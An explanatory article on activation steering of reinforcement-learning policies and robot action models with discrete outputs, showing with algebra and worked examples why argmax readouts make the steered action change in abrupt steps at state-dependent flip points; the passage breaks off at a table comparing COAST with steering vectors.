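# Activation steering of reinforcement-learning policies with discrete actions: why its effects come in steps

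## Policies that choose among a few actions, and vectors added inside them

Activation steering changes the behaviour of a trained neural network without retraining it. While the network runs, the user adds a fixed list of numbers, called the steering vector, to its intermediate values, and the rest of the computation uses the altered values. Researchers have applied the technique to language models and to networks trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards what to do. Many reinforcement-learning networks must pick one action from a short list, such as the moves of a joystick. In these networks, increasing the size of the steering vector can leave the action unchanged over a wide range and then change it all at once.

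### A mouse in a maze

The agent is the program that acts and learns. One example is a simulated mouse in a small maze of square cells. At every step it chooses one of four actions: up, down, left or right. If it moves into a wall, it stays where it is. The state is the situation in which the mouse has to choose, here the layout of the walls and the positions of the mouse and a piece of cheese. The mouse receives a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, which ends the run, and 0 for every other step.

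The mouse should collect as much reward as possible over the whole run, and sooner rather than later. The return expresses this in one number: it is the sum of all rewards from the present step to the end, with later rewards shrunk. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

R_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + … up to the last step,

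where r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, cheese that the mouse reaches on its next move contributes 1 to the return, cheese on the second move 0.9, and cheese on the third 0.81.

A policy maps what the agent observes to an action, or to a probability for each action. A table with one row per state is enough for a small maze, but a video game has far too many possible screens for a table, so the policy is a neural network instead. The network of Mnih and colleagues received the last four frames of an Atari game, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. Its input included several frames because a single frame does not show motion, such as which way a ball is moving.

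### Two kinds of output

When the actions are discrete, meaning they form a finite list, the network usually outputs one number per action, called an action score. A last step, the readout, uses these scores to choose an action. Two designs are common, and their scores mean different things.

In the first design each score is a Q-value, an estimate of the return the agent will get if it takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. Suppose the mouse stands at a junction with the cheese two moves to the right. A dead end is to the left, the corridor it came from is below, and a wall is above. If the mouse goes right, it reaches the cheese on the second move, so the correct Q-value for "right" is 0.9. If it goes up, it wastes a move against the wall and reaches the cheese on the third, so the Q-value is 0.81. If it goes left or down, it has to step back again, so it reaches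 the cheese on the fourth move and the Q-value is about 0.73. A trained network estimates these four values, and its estimates may be off.

The readout is then argmax, which returns the position of the largest entry in a list, not the entry itself. As Bista (2026) explains in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a network with six actions produces six Q-values, and the index of the largest is the action. The action with the highest score is called the greedy action, and at the junction it is "right".

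The deep Q-network (DQN), which Mnih and colleagues introduced, follows this design. It has two convolutional layers (layers that scan an image for local patterns), then a layer of 256 units, then a linear output layer with one output for each valid action (4 to 18, depending on the game). One run of the network scores every action, whereas some earlier systems took the action as an input alongside the state and needed a separate run for each action. Because all the actions in a DQN share the same hidden layers, anything added to a hidden layer can change every score in that run.

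In the second design the scores are logits: unrestricted numbers that softmax converts into probabilities. Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one:

π(a | s) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b).

Here z_a is the logit of action a, the sum runs over all actions b, and π(a | s) is the probability of taking a in state s. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, describes this arrangement for discrete actions, with one network output per action and a softmax applied to the outputs. Agents trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that adjusts the policy directly instead of deriving it from Q-values, usually have this arrangement. *Multilinear Tensor Low-Rank Approximation for Policy-Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes each state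 as having a set of logits and the agent as sampling its action from the softmax distribution over them.

Suppose the mouse has a policy of this second kind, and its logits at the junction are 3 for right, 1 for up, and 0.5 each for down and left. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.77, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.06. The agent can sample an action from these probabilities or use argmax to pick the action with the largest logit, as a DQN does with its Q-values. "Right" is the greedy action under either design.

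### Gaps and margins

The action gap and the margin both measure how far ahead the greedy action is. The action gap is the difference between the highest and second-highest Q-values in a state. At the junction it is 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09. A margin is the greedy action's score minus the score of one other specified action, and it applies to both Q-values and logits. The margin of right over left is about 0.17 with the Q-values above and 2.5 with the logits.

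The last two figures should not be compared, because a difference between Q-values is in units of reward. The gap of 0.09 means that a mouse which bumps into the wall instead of going right loses 0.09 of discounted return, provided that the estimates are correct and it plays well from then on. If the reward for the cheese were 10 instead of 1, all the correct Q-values and the gap would be ten times as large, but the best action would stay the same. Q-values also depend on how rewards are processed during training. Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative one with −1, because scores differ so much from game to game. Their agents' Q-values therefore estimate a discounted sum of clipped rewards rather than the game score.

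Logits have no such unit. Adding 100 to all four leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit means nothing by itself. The difference between two logits measures relative probability, so a margin of m makes the greedy action e^m times as likely as the rival. The mouse's margin of 2 over "up" makes "right" about 7.4 times as likely, but that ratio doesn't measure how much cheese is at stake. If "right" is always the better choice at this junction, training can keep raising its probability towards 1, which widens the margin, while the loss from a wrong move remains 0.09. Two PPO agents with the same rewards and the same greedy behaviour can have quite different margins in the same state.

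### How to build a steering vector

A neural network computes in layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Let h be the list from one chosen layer. A steering vector v is a fixed list of the same length, and steering means adding a multiple of v to h and then running the later layers as usual. The network's weights do not change, so removing the vector restores the original behaviour.

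The vector has to come from somewhere. A common recipe is contrastive, and Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, set it out as an algorithm for language models:

1. Choose two inputs that differ in the property of interest and are otherwise alike. One of their pairs is the prompts "Love" and "Hate".
2. Run the network on each input and record the activations at one layer.
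3. Subtract the second record from the first. The difference is the steering vector.
4. Multiply it by a number, the coefficient, usually written α.
5. In later runs, on other inputs, add the result to the activations at that same layer and let the computation continue.

The method requires no training and only one pair of inputs. The person steering still has to choose the layer and the coefficient, which Turner and colleagues did by trying out values.

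The same method can be applied to a policy by using observations in place of prompts. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) applied it to a PPO-trained network with five actions. In a blog post about the same network, Turner explains the arithmetic with a toy version whose hidden layer holds only two numbers. An observation of a maze with cheese produces activations of (1, 3), and the same maze without the cheese produces (0, 2). The difference, (1, 1), is a "cheese vector". If the activations are (4, 2) when the mouse is on another square, adding the vector with α = 1 changes them to (5, 3), and α = 2 changes them to (6, 4). Setting α = −1 subtracts the vector and gives (3, 1).

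Subtracting the cheese vector from the activations for the original observation has the same effect as deleting the cheese from the picture, since (1, 3) − (1, 1) gives (0, 2), the activations without cheese. But the experimenter records both runs with the mouse on its starting square and then applies the vector all over the maze. As Turner points out, the subtraction no longer gives the activations without cheese on other squares, so experiments are needed to find out whether the vector still has the intended effect there.

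In general form, which is how Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, write it for a policy, the intervention is

h ← h + αv.

The arrow means that the right-hand side replaces the old value of h. Instead of using a single pair of inputs, one can compute v as the mean activation over a positive set of inputs minus the mean over a negative set. The main restriction of the contrastive method, with or without averaging, is that the two inputs must differ in something the network receives. Poupart and colleagues describe two demonstrations that start at the same fork and take different routes. The observation at the fork is the same in both, so in a network whose activations depend only on the current observation, the activations are also the same and their difference is zero. Later squares along the two routes give a non-zero difference, but it reflects where the agent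 went and may not affect the choice at the fork. For this reason, Poupart and colleagues build v from gradients of the policy. The vector is added in the same way however it is obtained.

The strength of the push depends on the size of v as well as on α. Doubling every entry of v and halving α gives the same push, so a coefficient of 2 may give pushes of very different strength for two different vectors.

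### A smooth push and a short list

In the formula, the displacement of the activations is proportional to α. For a robot whose policy outputs a motor force, a slightly larger α could produce a slightly larger force. The mouse has only four moves, and there is no action between going right and going up. Somewhere between the activations and the move, a continuous quantity has to be converted into one of those four choices.

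An experimenter can observe this with a sweep, which involves running the network on one state with α = 0, noting the greedy action, and repeating the run with larger and larger α. The input has to stay the same throughout. If the mouse were free to walk, the first changed move would take it to a different square, and the later readings would no longer be for the original state.

Suppose the experimenter has a vector meant to send the mouse left and tests it at a range of strengths in two states, A and B. Without steering, the greedy action is "right" in both. The figures below are invented for illustration.

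| α | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy action in state A | right | right | left | left | left | left | left |
| Greedy action in state B | right | right | right | right | right | right | left |

In the table, the greedy action changes between coefficients of 0.5 and 1 in state A, and between 2.5 and 3 in state B. The flip point of a state is the smallest positive coefficient at which its greedy action changes. The table gives only a range for each flip point, which a sweep in finer steps would narrow. The dead zone is the range of coefficients over which the greedy action stays the same. For positive α it runs from 0 up to the flip point, and it normally extends into negative values too. Some states may have no flip point for a given vector, for instance where the vector favours the action that was already ahead.

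Both terms refer only to the greedy action. An agent that samples from a softmax may well behave differently inside the dead zone, because its action probabilities can shift while the most probable action stays the same.

Setting α = 1.5 moves the activations by exactly 1.5v in both states, but it changes the action only in state A. An experimenter who tested only one state at this α would conclude that the vector works if they chose state A, or that it does nothing if they chose state B.

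## How argmax turns a growing vector into a sudden change of action

When the user adds the steering vector to the last hidden layer, only the linear output layer lies between the vector and the action scores. That layer followed by argmax is enough to produce the jump, and simple algebra gives its exact position. In a DQN, the last hidden layer is the one with 256 units. Poupart and colleagues steered a small gridworld policy at its second hidden layer, and the policy's 484 parameters match a network in which that layer is the last one before the output (8 inputs, two layers of 16 units and 4 actions).

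### Each score follows a straight line

In a linear output layer, every action a has its own list of weights, w_a, and its own constant, c_a. Its score is

z_a = w_a·h + c_a.

The dot stands for multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding up the products. Steering replaces h with h + αv, which gives

z_a(α) = w_a·(h + αv) + c_a = z_a + α(w_a·v).

The score starts at its unsteered value z_a and changes by w_a·v, the action's gain, for each unit of α. If the weights for "up" are (0.3, 0.2) and the vector is (1, 1), the gain of "up" is 0.5. The gain does not depend on the activations h, so it is the same in every state.

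For a contrastive vector, an action's gain is its average score on the positive inputs minus its average score on the negative inputs. With a cheese vector recorded at this layer, the gain of "right" is how much the cheese raised the score of "right" at the mouse's starting square. Steering with α = 1 adds that same amount to the score of "right" at every square, including squares where the cheese is to the left.

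### The flip point

Let "top" be the greedy action without steering and b any rival. The margin of top over b is m_b = z_top − z_b. Subtracting one straight line from another gives the steered margin:

m_b(α) = m_b − α g_b, where g_b = (w_b − w_top)·v.

The margin slope g_b is the rival's gain minus the gain of the top action. When it is positive, the margin shrinks at a constant rate and reaches zero at α = m_b / g_b. When it is zero, the margin never changes, and when it is negative, the rival falls further behind as α grows. The greedy action changes as soon as one margin reaches zero, so the flip point is

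α* = the smallest value of m_b / g_b among the rivals with g_b > 0.

If no rival has a positive slope, the state has no flip point. At exactly α*, two actions tie, and the software's tie-breaking rule determines which is selected. Just above α*, argmax selects the rival. For negative coefficients, the same reasoning applies to rivals with negative slopes, and the ratio closest to zero marks the lower end of the dead zone.

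The margin therefore shrinks at a constant rate throughout the dead zone. Argmax depends only on which score is largest, so margins of 3 and 0.01 lead to the same action, and the action changes abruptly when the margin passes through zero.

Multiplying all the weights and constants of the output layer by ten makes every margin and every slope ten times as large, so the flip points stay where they were. A softmax temperature also leaves them in place, because it divides all the logits by the same number. A large margin is therefore not evidence of a distant flip point unless one also knows the slope. Doubling the length of v, however, halves every flip point.

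*RAPTOR* (2026) uses a version of this formula for a choice between two options. Its probe is a linear classifier that predicts from the activations whether a concept is present, and its single logit changes linearly with α. For each input, the method calculates the smallest coefficient that meets a target probability. This coefficient is the target logit minus the current logit, divided by the slope, or zero if the activations already meet the target. If the target probability is one half, the target logit is 0 and the result is the coefficient at which the classifier's answer flips.

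### Pushing all the scores at once

The formula depends only on differences between gains, so a vector that raises all the scores equally has a margin slope of zero for every rival and never changes the greedy action, however large α becomes.

Q-values usually have a large part in common, which a steering vector can shift without changing the action. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports that, for an agent trained on the Atari game Seaquest, the average value of the states it visited was about 15, while the average action gap was roughly 0.04. A vector could add 5 to every Q-value without changing any of this agent's moves. In a state with a gap of 0.04, however, adding 0.05 to the second-best action alone would change the move. An experimenter who judges a vector by how far it shifts the Q-values may therefore greatly overestimate its effect on the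 agent's actions.

The dueling architecture, a variant of the DQN, has a separate component for the common part. As *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026) sets out, the network calculates

Q(s, a) = B(s) + Z(s, a),

where B(s) is the mean Q-value in state s and Z(s, a) is the amount by which action a differs from that mean. One stream of layers produces B and another produces Z. A vector added inside the stream that produces B changes all the Q-values by the same amount, so it cannot change the greedy action at any coefficient.

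### Two states, one vector

In this invented example, a policy has three actions, left (L), right (R) and up (U), and a vector has gains of 0 for L, 0.2 for R and 0.5 for U. The example's two states, A and B, are different from the earlier pair with those names. In state A, the unsteered scores are 2.0 for L, 1.5 for R and 0.5 for U. State B has the same scores for R and U, but L scores 5.0. L is the greedy action in both states.

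| State and rival | Margin of L over the rival | Margin slope | Margin divided by slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, R | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| A, U | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| B, R | 3.5 | 0.2 | 17.5 |
| B, U | 4.5 | 0.5 | 9 |

In state A, the greedy action changes from L to R at α = 2.5, the smaller of the state's two ratios. U passes L at α = 3, but the action stays R because R is already ahead of both. U started 1.0 behind R and gains 0.3 on it per unit of α, so it takes the lead at α = 1.0 / 0.3 ≈ 3.33. In state B, U has the smaller ratio, so the greedy action changes directly from L to U at α = 9.

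| α | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores in A (L, R, U) | 2.0, 1.5, 0.5 | 2.0, 1.9, 1.5 | 2.0, 2.1, 2.0 | 2.0, 2.3, 2.5 | 2.0, 2.5, 3.0 | 2.0, 3.5, 5.5 |
| Greedy action in A | L | L | R | U | U | U |
| Scores in B (L, R, U) | 5.0, 1.5, 0.5 | 5.0, 1.9, 1.5 | 5.0, 2.1, 2.0 | 5.0, 2.3, 2.5 | 5.0, 2.5, 3.0 | 5.0, 3.5, 5.5 |
| Greedy action in B | L | L | L | L | L | U |

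Without steering, R is the runner-up in state B, but U overtakes L first because it gains on L two and a half times as fast as R does, despite starting further behind. The gap between the best and second-best scores is therefore not enough to predict either the flip point or the next action. In B, a prediction based on that gap would be a flip to R at 17.5, but the policy flips to U at 9.

At α = 5, U has gained 2.5 points on L in both states. The vector looks strong in state A because the greedy action has already changed twice, and useless in state B because the action has not changed at all. In B, the gain has reduced L's margin over U from 4.5 to 2.0, which an experimenter can see by recording the scores as well as the actions.

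A sweep can also miss an action if the tested coefficients are too far apart. In state A, R leads only from 2.5 to 3.33, so a sweep that tested 0, 2 and 4 would show a direct change from L to U.

### Each action gets at most one turn

If we plot the three scores of a state against α, we get three straight lines. The greedy action at each α is the one whose line is highest there, and these highest points form the upper envelope. When one line overtakes another as α increases, it has the greater slope, so it stays above the other line for all larger α. An action that has been overtaken therefore cannot become greedy again, and each action is greedy on at most one interval of α.

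The same result follows from the geometry of the activations. In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) write the condition for one class to win as a list of inequalities, one per rival. Each inequality confines the activations to one side of a flat boundary. An action wins where all these half-spaces overlap, and this region has no dents or holes. Steering moves the activations along a straight line, which can enter and leave such a region only once.

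With n actions, a sweep over all positive and negative coefficients can therefore contain at most n − 1 switches. That is three for the mouse with its four moves and seventeen for an Atari game with eighteen actions. As α increases, each new greedy action must have a larger gain than the one it replaces. If an action disappears and then comes back during a sweep, the scores did not all change linearly with α, probably because the vector passed through nonlinear layers before the output.

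An experimenter can calculate every switch from a single unsteered run plus the gains:

1. Begin with the current greedy action.
2. For each action with a larger gain, divide how far it trails in the unsteered scores by the difference in gains.
3. The smallest ratio is the next switch, and the action it belongs to becomes the greedy one.
4. Repeat from that action until no other action has a larger gain.

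At later switches, the action with the larger gain could already be ahead only if it had overtaken the other action earlier, which the procedure rules out for positive α.

Machine translation researchers have long relied on this argument. In *Minimum Error Rate Training and the Convex Hull Semiring*, Dyer (2013) describes a way to tune a translation system that scores a list of candidate translations and picks the one with the highest score. The method moves the system's weights in a fixed direction and works out which candidate wins at each step size. The features of each candidate stay fixed, whereas steering changes the activations and leaves the weights alone. In both cases, every option's score plotted against step size is a straight line. Dyer calls a candidate "obscured" if its line lies below some other line at every step size, as the line for R does in state B.

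Dyer also gives a way to find obscured options without drawing the lines. Each line becomes a point whose horizontal coordinate is the gain and whose vertical coordinate is minus the unsteered score. Options that win at some coefficient lie on the lower edge of the outline around all the points, and the slope of each segment of that edge is the coefficient at which one option replaces the next. In state B the points are (0, −5) for L, (0.2, −1.5) for R and (0.5, −0.5) for U. The line from L to U has a slope of 4.5 / 0.5 = 9, and its height at a gain of 0.2 is −3.2. R is above it at −1.5, so R never wins. In state A, L is at (0, −2) and the other points are unchanged, so the line's height at a gain of 0.2 is −1.4. R is now slightly below the line, so it wins over a short range of coefficients.

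R does not appear in state B, but a different vector could favour it there. Some output layers do contain classes that no activations can select. Grivas and colleagues found such classes in 13 of the 150 language and translation models they tested. The number of inputs to the output layer limits which rankings of the classes are possible only when it is smaller than the number of classes minus one. A DQN with 256 inputs to its output layer and at most 18 actions is far above this threshold.

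Combining many states hides the jumps. *Scalable Machine Translation in Memory Constrained Environments* (2016) notes that the error on one sentence is a step function of the weight being tuned, and that summing these functions over many sentences gives a step function with finer steps. The share of states in which a steered policy chooses U behaves the same way. With two states, A and B, the share starts at zero, rises to one half at 3.33 and reaches one at 9. With ten thousand states, the steps may be so small that the curve looks smooth, even though the action in each state still changes abruptly.

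### Very large coefficients

As α grows, the term α(w_a·v) eventually outweighs any differences between the unsteered scores. The policy then selects the action with the largest gain in every state. In the example this action is U, which it selects in both states once α is above 9. When α is large and negative, the policy selects the action with the smallest gain, which is L here. If two actions share the largest gain, the choice between them still depends on the unsteered scores.

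A mouse steered this hard would choose to move up in every square, even those with a wall above. Getting the intended action at a very large coefficient is therefore weak evidence that a vector represents anything like a goal. Almost any vector will produce some constant action if it is large enough, and a contrastive vector will produce the action whose average score rose the most from the negative to the positive inputs.

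In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove a corresponding result for a simplified language model with a linear output layer, where tokens (words or pieces of words) take the place of actions. They define a token's log-odds as its average log-probability over the positive contexts minus its average over the negative ones. In their model, this equals the token's gain, apart from a constant shared by all tokens. As α grows, all the probability moves to the tokens with the largest log-odds. Most other tokens become more likely at first and then less likely, and the coefficient at which they peak varies with the context.

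The proof assumes that the model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly, so Taimeskhanov and colleagues also steered eleven real language models. A few tokens dominated at large α, as the theory predicts. These were the tokens with extreme log-odds when steering was applied at the final layer, but generally not when it was applied at intermediate layers. With a vector for joy and α = 200, the ten most probable next tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". These experiments support the large-coefficient limit for language models but did not include reinforcement-learning policies.

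### Why the flip point differs between states

The flip point is a ratio, so it can vary with the margin or the slope. States A and B have the same slopes, so their flip points of 2.5 and 9 differ only because L starts with a larger lead in B.

Margins can be very small even when one of the two actions is a bad habit. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that can eat cake or abstain. Cake brings a reward of 1 but half the time leads to a bad state the agent never escapes. The value of that state is chosen so that the Q-value is −ε for eating cake once and 0 for abstaining, where ε is any positive number. If a vector gives cake a margin slope of 0.2, the flip point is 5ε, or 0.05 when ε is 0.01. The Q-value of −ε assumes the agent abstains after the first slice, so a steered agent that eats cake at every opportunity does worse than −ε.

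With a linear output layer, the slopes depend on the state only through which action is on top. The example vector has just three sets of slopes:

| Greedy action without steering | Slope of L | Slope of R | Slope of U |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | – | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| R | −0.2 | – | 0.3 |
| U | −0.5 | −0.3 | – |

U overcomes a lead of 1.5 at α = 3 if L is ahead and at α = 5 if R is ahead. If U is already the greedy action, a positive coefficient never changes the action. States with the same greedy action flip at different coefficients only because their margins differ. But when the vector is added at an earlier layer, the slopes can also differ between these states.

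A map of the states where the action changed at one coefficient shows which states have flip points below that coefficient, as long as no action has switched back. Mini and colleagues drew such a map for a maze after adding a "top-right vector". The map doesn't show how close the unchanged states were to flipping. Measuring that requires the policy's action scores or probabilities in those states.

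Poupart and colleagues give action probabilities for each square of their gridworld, where one route to the goal runs along the top and another along the bottom. At the start square, the unsteered policy gave "down" a probability of 0.54 and "up" 0.42, a margin of about 0.25 in logits. On the six other squares, the greedy action led by at least 2.3 in logits. A vector built to favour the top route, at the strength the experimenters had selected, changed the greedy action only at the start, where "up" rose to 0.73 and "down" fell to 0.19. In the top right corner, the probability of "down" fell from 0.93 to 0.75, but "down" remained the greedy action. The steered figures are averages over five fitted vectors, and the vectors acted on both hidden layers, so the straight-line formula does not apply exactly. The result fits the expectation that narrow margins flip first, but with results at only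 one strength per vector, we cannot tell at what strength each flip occurs.

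## Softmax sampling, temperature and other readouts

An agent that samples its actions can behave differently well before its greedy action changes, because the softmax probabilities shift gradually as the margin between logits shrinks.

### The S-curve and its width

Many softmax readouts divide every logit by a positive number, the temperature T, before they apply the exponential. The earlier examples used T = 1. To compare a rival b with the top action, divide one probability by the other. The sums in the softmax formula cancel. With the vector added at the last hidden layer, the logarithm of the ratio, the log-odds of the two actions, is

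ln [π(b | s) / π(top | s)] = (α g_b − m_b) / T,

where m_b is the unsteered margin and g_b the margin slope. The log-odds follow a straight line in α and reach zero at α = m_b / g_b, where the two actions are equally likely.

If no other action has an appreciable probability, the rival's probability is

p = 1 / (1 + exp((m_b − α g_b) / T)).

Plotted against α, this is an S-curve. It starts close to 0, passes one half at the flip point and levels off close to 1. At a probability of 10 per cent the log-odds are −ln 9, and at 90 per cent they are +ln 9. They rise by g_b / T per unit of α, so the distance between those two points is

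width = 2 ln 9 · T / g_b ≈ 4.4 T / g_b.

The margin sets the centre of the curve but doesn't affect its width. With a slope of 0.2, the width is 22 units of α at T = 1 and 1.1 units at T = 0.05. As T approaches 0, the width shrinks to 0 and the curve becomes the argmax step, at the same flip point.

The table shows the probabilities of L, R and U in state A of the previous section, where the greedy action changes from L to R at α = 2.5 and from R to U at about 3.33.

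| α | 0 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.55, 0.33, 0.12 | 0.40, 0.36, 0.24 | 0.36, 0.36, 0.28 | 0.32, 0.36, 0.32 | 0.25, 0.34, 0.41 | 0.19, 0.31, 0.51 |
| T = 0.05 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.88, 0.12, 0.00 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.00 | 0.11, 0.79, 0.11 | 0.00, 0.02, 0.98 | 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 |

At T = 1, the sampled behaviour does not change abruptly at α = 2.5. The probability of L falls from α = 0 onwards, both before and after that point. The probability of R barely changes over the whole range, although R is the greedy action for part of it. An action becomes more likely as α increases only while its gain is above the probability-weighted average gain of all the actions. In state A, that average reaches R's gain of 0.2 at α ≈ 2.2, so R starts to become less likely before it becomes the greedy action. At T = 0.05, however, R is clearly the most likely action for part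 of the range.

### Why a confident state still looks flat

The S-curve is steep only in the middle. With two actions, its steepness is p(1 − p) g_b / T, which is about 25 times smaller at p = 0.01 than at p = 0.5. A coefficient of 2.5 lowers the probability of L from 0.55 to 0.36 in state A but only from 0.96 to 0.92 in state B, even though the log-odds change by the same amount in both states.

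An experimenter who counts sampled actions could easily miss the change in B, because with a hundred draws at each coefficient, chance typically moves an observed share of 4 per cent by about two percentage points. Reading the logits directly avoids this noise. One can also choose α by its overall effect on the probabilities, measured as a KL divergence, as Poupart and colleagues do.

A small change in action probabilities in each state can still matter over a long run, even if the greedy action stays the same in every state. If an agent passes through 50 similar states and steering raises the probability of a bad move from 1 to 3 per cent in each, the chance of at least one bad move rises from 39 to 78 per cent.

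Training can keep raising the probability of the best action, which lengthens the flat part of the curve. For example, with two actions, a margin of 3, a slope of 0.2 and T = 1, the rival action starts at a probability of 5 per cent, reaches 10 per cent at α ≈ 4 and reaches 50 per cent at the flip point, α = 15. If further training multiplies the output weights and constants by five, the effect is the same as dividing the temperature by five. The flip point stays at 15, but the rival action now starts below one in a million and reaches 10 per cent only at α ≈ 12.8.

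If training doubles the margin but leaves the slope unchanged, the curve keeps its width and moves to the right. The rival action then reaches a probability of 10 per cent at α ≈ 19 and overtakes the original action at α = 30. In both cases, a coefficient of 10 visibly affects the early policy but has almost no effect on the later one. These figures follow from the formula. How the margins and slopes of a particular network change during training has to be measured.

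### Epsilon-greedy choice and forbidden moves

Randomness alone does not smooth out the step. An epsilon-greedy agent takes the greedy action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks uniformly from all the actions. With four moves and ε = 0.1, the greedy move has a probability of 0.925 and each of the others 0.025. These probabilities don't depend on the size of the margins, so they stay constant throughout the dead zone. At the flip point, the old and new greedy moves abruptly swap probabilities.

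Some programs mask forbidden moves, removing them before applying argmax or softmax. If R is forbidden in state A, L stays the greedy action until U passes it at α = 3, rather than until R passes it at α = 2.5. If U is forbidden in state B, the flip point moves from α = 9 to α = 17.5. As long as the unsteered greedy action is allowed, masking can only delay the flip or leave it where it was. If L is forbidden in state A, R is the greedy action from the start, and U passes it at α ≈ 3.33.

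Masking also changes what happens at very large coefficients. "Up" has the largest gain, so the mouse still moves up where that is allowed. Where a wall blocks it, the mouse takes the allowed move with the largest gain instead of running into the wall.

### Movements cut into bins

Some robot policies also choose their movements from a list. A vision-language-action model (VLA) receives camera images and an instruction in words, and outputs commands for a robot. Developers usually train it to imitate recorded demonstrations instead of using rewards, but this doesn't change the arithmetic of the readout. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* that the most common approach is to reserve some of a language model's rarely used tokens as action tokens, which the system decodes into commands.

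In the simplest version, each token stands for one bin, a small range of movement. Suppose the bins are 0.1 cm wide and the unsteered score of the bin centred on x is −(x − μ)² / (2σ²), a single hump with its peak at μ. Suppose also that the vector's gain for that bin is kx, so it favours larger movements. The steered score is

−(x − μ)² / (2σ²) + αkx,

and its peak is at x = μ + αkσ². The peak moves smoothly with α, while argmax moves along from one bin to the next. With k = 1 and σ = 0.2, it moves one bin for every 2.5 units of α. With σ = 0.1, a narrower hump and hence a more confident policy, each bin takes 10 units. Fine bins can therefore make a series of flips look like a smooth response.

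Some flips are large. If a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, the scores may have two peaks, and argmax can jump from one to the other without selecting any bin in between. Token models also generate each token using the earlier ones as input, so one flipped token can alter the rest of the movement.

Häon and colleagues steered one such model, OpenVLA, in simulation. They replaced the activations of selected neurons with a fixed value, whereas a steering vector would add to them. They chose neurons that would favour words related to "fast" or "slow" if their contribution went straight to the output layer. They tried values from 2 to 20 on groups of 10 or 20 neurons, with ten runs on each of ten tasks. On average, the robot's hand moved about 28 per cent more when they set the "fast" neurons than when they set the "slow" ones.

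The model had learned to output only action tokens, so raising the scores of words could not move the arm. The neurons must have affected the scores of action tokens, either directly or through later layers. The averages show that steering can change how much a token model moves the arm, but not the coefficient at which any single token flipped.

### Outputs without argmax

Other VLAs produce continuous numbers by flow matching. The model starts from a list of random numbers, a_0, and a part of the network called the action expert corrects it in M steps. Khayatan, Meziane and colleagues (2026), in *DiMaS*, write each step as

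a_{m+1} = a_m + (1/M) f(a_m, m, c),

where c is the model's encoding of the images and the instruction. After the last step, the system converts the list into movements. At no point does it pick the highest of several scores, so a slightly larger α can produce a slightly different movement.

In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) give the closest comparison of the two kinds of output. They tested π0, which uses flow matching, and π0-FAST, a model from the same family that generates action tokens. For each part of the robot's command, such as vertical movement, they fitted a linear predictor to the activations and used its weights as the steering vector. They varied the coefficient and the layer, and averaged the change in output over 50 episodes in LIBERO, a simulator of household tasks.

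In both models, the average of each of the six continuous commands changed gradually with α, and larger coefficients generally had larger effects. The gripper command, which has only two values (open and closed), responded less regularly. An average over 50 episodes, like a share taken over many states, can hide flips of single tokens in π0-FAST. Still, the results show that a model's average behaviour can change smoothly even when it uses action tokens.

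A policy without argmax can still be hard to steer. Khayatan and colleagues studied two flow-matching models, π0.5 and SmolVLA. In SmolVLA's action expert, a linear classifier could separate fast from slow movements almost perfectly in the later correction steps. Yet adding a vector often left the speed unchanged, and attempts to raise the speed often changed it in the same direction as attempts to lower it. Shifting the activations just far enough to flip the classifier's output barely moved them. The fast and slow activations also had distributions of different shapes, so no shift in a fixed direction could turn one into the other.

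Buurmeijer and colleagues had more success with π0.5. They recalculated the size of the push for each set of activations and kept the robot's lift within set limits far more often, with task success still high. Khayatan and colleagues targeted a different behaviour and measured it differently, so it is still unclear how well linear steering works on flow-matching models.

Thresholds can also come from the task. Khayatan and colleagues' own method moves the activations a fraction of the way towards those of the desired behaviour. Larger fractions made π0.5 slower, but its success rate fell only once the fraction exceeded 0.5. When they reduced vertical movement, the arm sometimes stayed too low to lift an object into a basket, so a continuous change in height can determine whether a run succeeds.

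### COAST on denoising and token models

Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, steered both π0.5 and π0-FAST. The method has four steps:

1. Run the policy 15 times on a task, record the activations at one layer and sort them by success and failure.
2. For each group, compute a matrix called a conceptor. It preserves directions in which the activations vary a lot and shrinks those in which they vary little.
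3. Combine the two into a matrix C that favours directions prominent in the successes and absent from the failures.
4. During later runs, replace the activations h with (1 − β)h + βCh, where β is a strength between 0 and 1.

COAST therefore multiplies the activations h by a matrix C instead of adding a fixed vector. If h feeds directly into a linear output layer, the score of action a becomes z_a + β w_a·(Ch − h). The score is still linear in β, so argmax would still produce flip points, but the slope depends on the activations in each state.

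Miao and colleagues compared COAST with a contrastive steering vector built from successful and failed runs and scaled to length 1. The table gives average success rates on LIBERO's longer tasks and on ten tasks from MetaWorld, a simulator of tabletop manipulation. The COAST figures are for a single matrix used throughout a run.

| Benchmark | Model and output | Unsteered | Steering vector | COAST |
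|---|---|---|---|---|
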